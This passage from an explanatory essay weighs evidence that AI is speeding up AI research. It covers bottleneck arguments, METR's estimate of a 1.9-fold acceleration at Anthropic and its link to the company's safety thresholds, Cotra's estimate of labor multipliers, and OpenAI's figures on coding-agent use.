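How persuasive this is depends on the units. A chess program with ten times the computing power of its rival has odds of about 4 to 1, and one with a hundred times the power has odds of about 16 to 1. Measured by odds instead of rating points, playing strength also grows exponentially. Nobody knows which unit is right for general intelligence. The feedback depends on how much research a better AI can do, which neither chess ratings nor weather forecasts measure.

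Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast but leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, so research is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would take 20 days. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to show that AI will also speed up or avoid the slow parts, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

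Physical limits must eventually stop any growth of this kind, but how far away they are matters much more for forecasting superintelligence. At the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that Genewein and colleagues report, ten doublings equal a little more than six years of ordinary progress. An explosion that stopped after ten doublings would be very small by the standards Thorstad discusses, but it could be enough to reach superintelligence.

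Another limit might be that some things are impossible to predict however intelligent one is. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* considers the argument that predicting further ahead takes exponentially more measurement and calculation, as in weather forecasting. The limit is real, but people do not seem to be close to it. In one forecasting tournament, the best participants were as accurate 300 days ahead as the others were 100 days ahead, mostly without expert knowledge of the subjects. The paper also reviews research suggesting that people become real experts only where they get quick, clear feedback. Slow feedback could be an obstacle for AI researchers too, since a company may not learn for a year or more whether it chose the right research direction.

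Thorstad's objections make endless acceleration look unlikely, but they are much weaker against a few years of it. His paper also came out before anyone had good measurements of AI speeding up AI research.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most important measurement so far is METR's study of Anthropic, in which a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) explains METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

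Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's earlier progress on the index had been rather slow, so it may have been partly catching up. METR also mentioned that Anthropic's models may have become too closely fitted to the benchmarks. All of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and other work may have sped up less.

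Anthropic's unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for one step up, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's public figure for the speedup was lower than METR's, although the company might seem to have had a reason to exaggerate. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the study appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic had put the speedup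 at "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private version of the same report. Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

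### What caused the speedup

A company's AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. When Claude Mythos appeared, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the faster progress. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. METR later had access to Anthropic's training data and concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

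New methods could also explain the speedup. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress had already sped up around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the arrival of those models. Their arrival alone therefore cannot explain a speedup that came later, but a further improvement in how companies train them could.

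METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If both that estimate and the 1.9 figure are right, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80%, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR also thought that other factors probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

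Cotra works backward from the doubling in the pace of progress to estimate how much AI must be helping each researcher. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms, and only algorithmic progress sped up. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the credit. She then assumes that labor and experimental computing matter equally, so she squares that range to estimate that AI has multiplied researchers' labor by four to nine. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises this to about ten.

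The amount of extra labor needed to speed up algorithmic progress depends heavily on how important computing is for experiments. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes a 3.7-fold increase in labor if labor has a share of 0.7 in the equation for research effort, but about a 21-fold increase if its share is 0.3.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, a speedup of about 12 times, in informal polls. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. In a May review of an earlier staff survey, METR (2026) had already criticized the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Agreement between a rough calculation and such a poll is only weak evidence.

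### Research speed inside OpenAI

OpenAI's September report measures researchers' use of AI more directly than it measures progress. Before June 2026, the company's coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices.

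An agent's working day may be worth much more or much less than a person's, so these figures do not measure a speedup. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. Agents spent very little of their effort on high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose as agent use increased, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal, which could explain some of the rise. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than one would infer from these numbers, because the work that AI cannot do will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

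In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week the computing that researchers used for training experiments on those models fell by 59%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing to other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting for computers. At a company in that position, adding more AI researchers would partly just lengthen the queue, as the model with a separate term for experimental computing predicts.

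### A single speedup or a continuing one

Even if AI caused all of the doubling at Anthropic, this would not show that r is above 1. Suppose AI multiplies research labor by ten and then stops improving as a researcher. Progress speeds up at first, then returns to its old rate as ideas become harder to find. If r is 1 and labor is the only input, the software ends up ten times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. At a threefold improvement a year, a forecast from the old trend would be about two years late, which is a large error even though no explosion occurred.

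In a true feedback, the rate of progress would keep rising even if the company stopped adding staff and computers. Nobody has been able to observe this, because AI companies are adding both as fast as they can. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. Another year of measurements should help. If r is low and AI's usefulness to researchers levels off, Anthropic's progress should start slowing toward its old rate. If its progress speeds up again without a matching increase in computing power, forecasters should give much more weight to the accelerating case.
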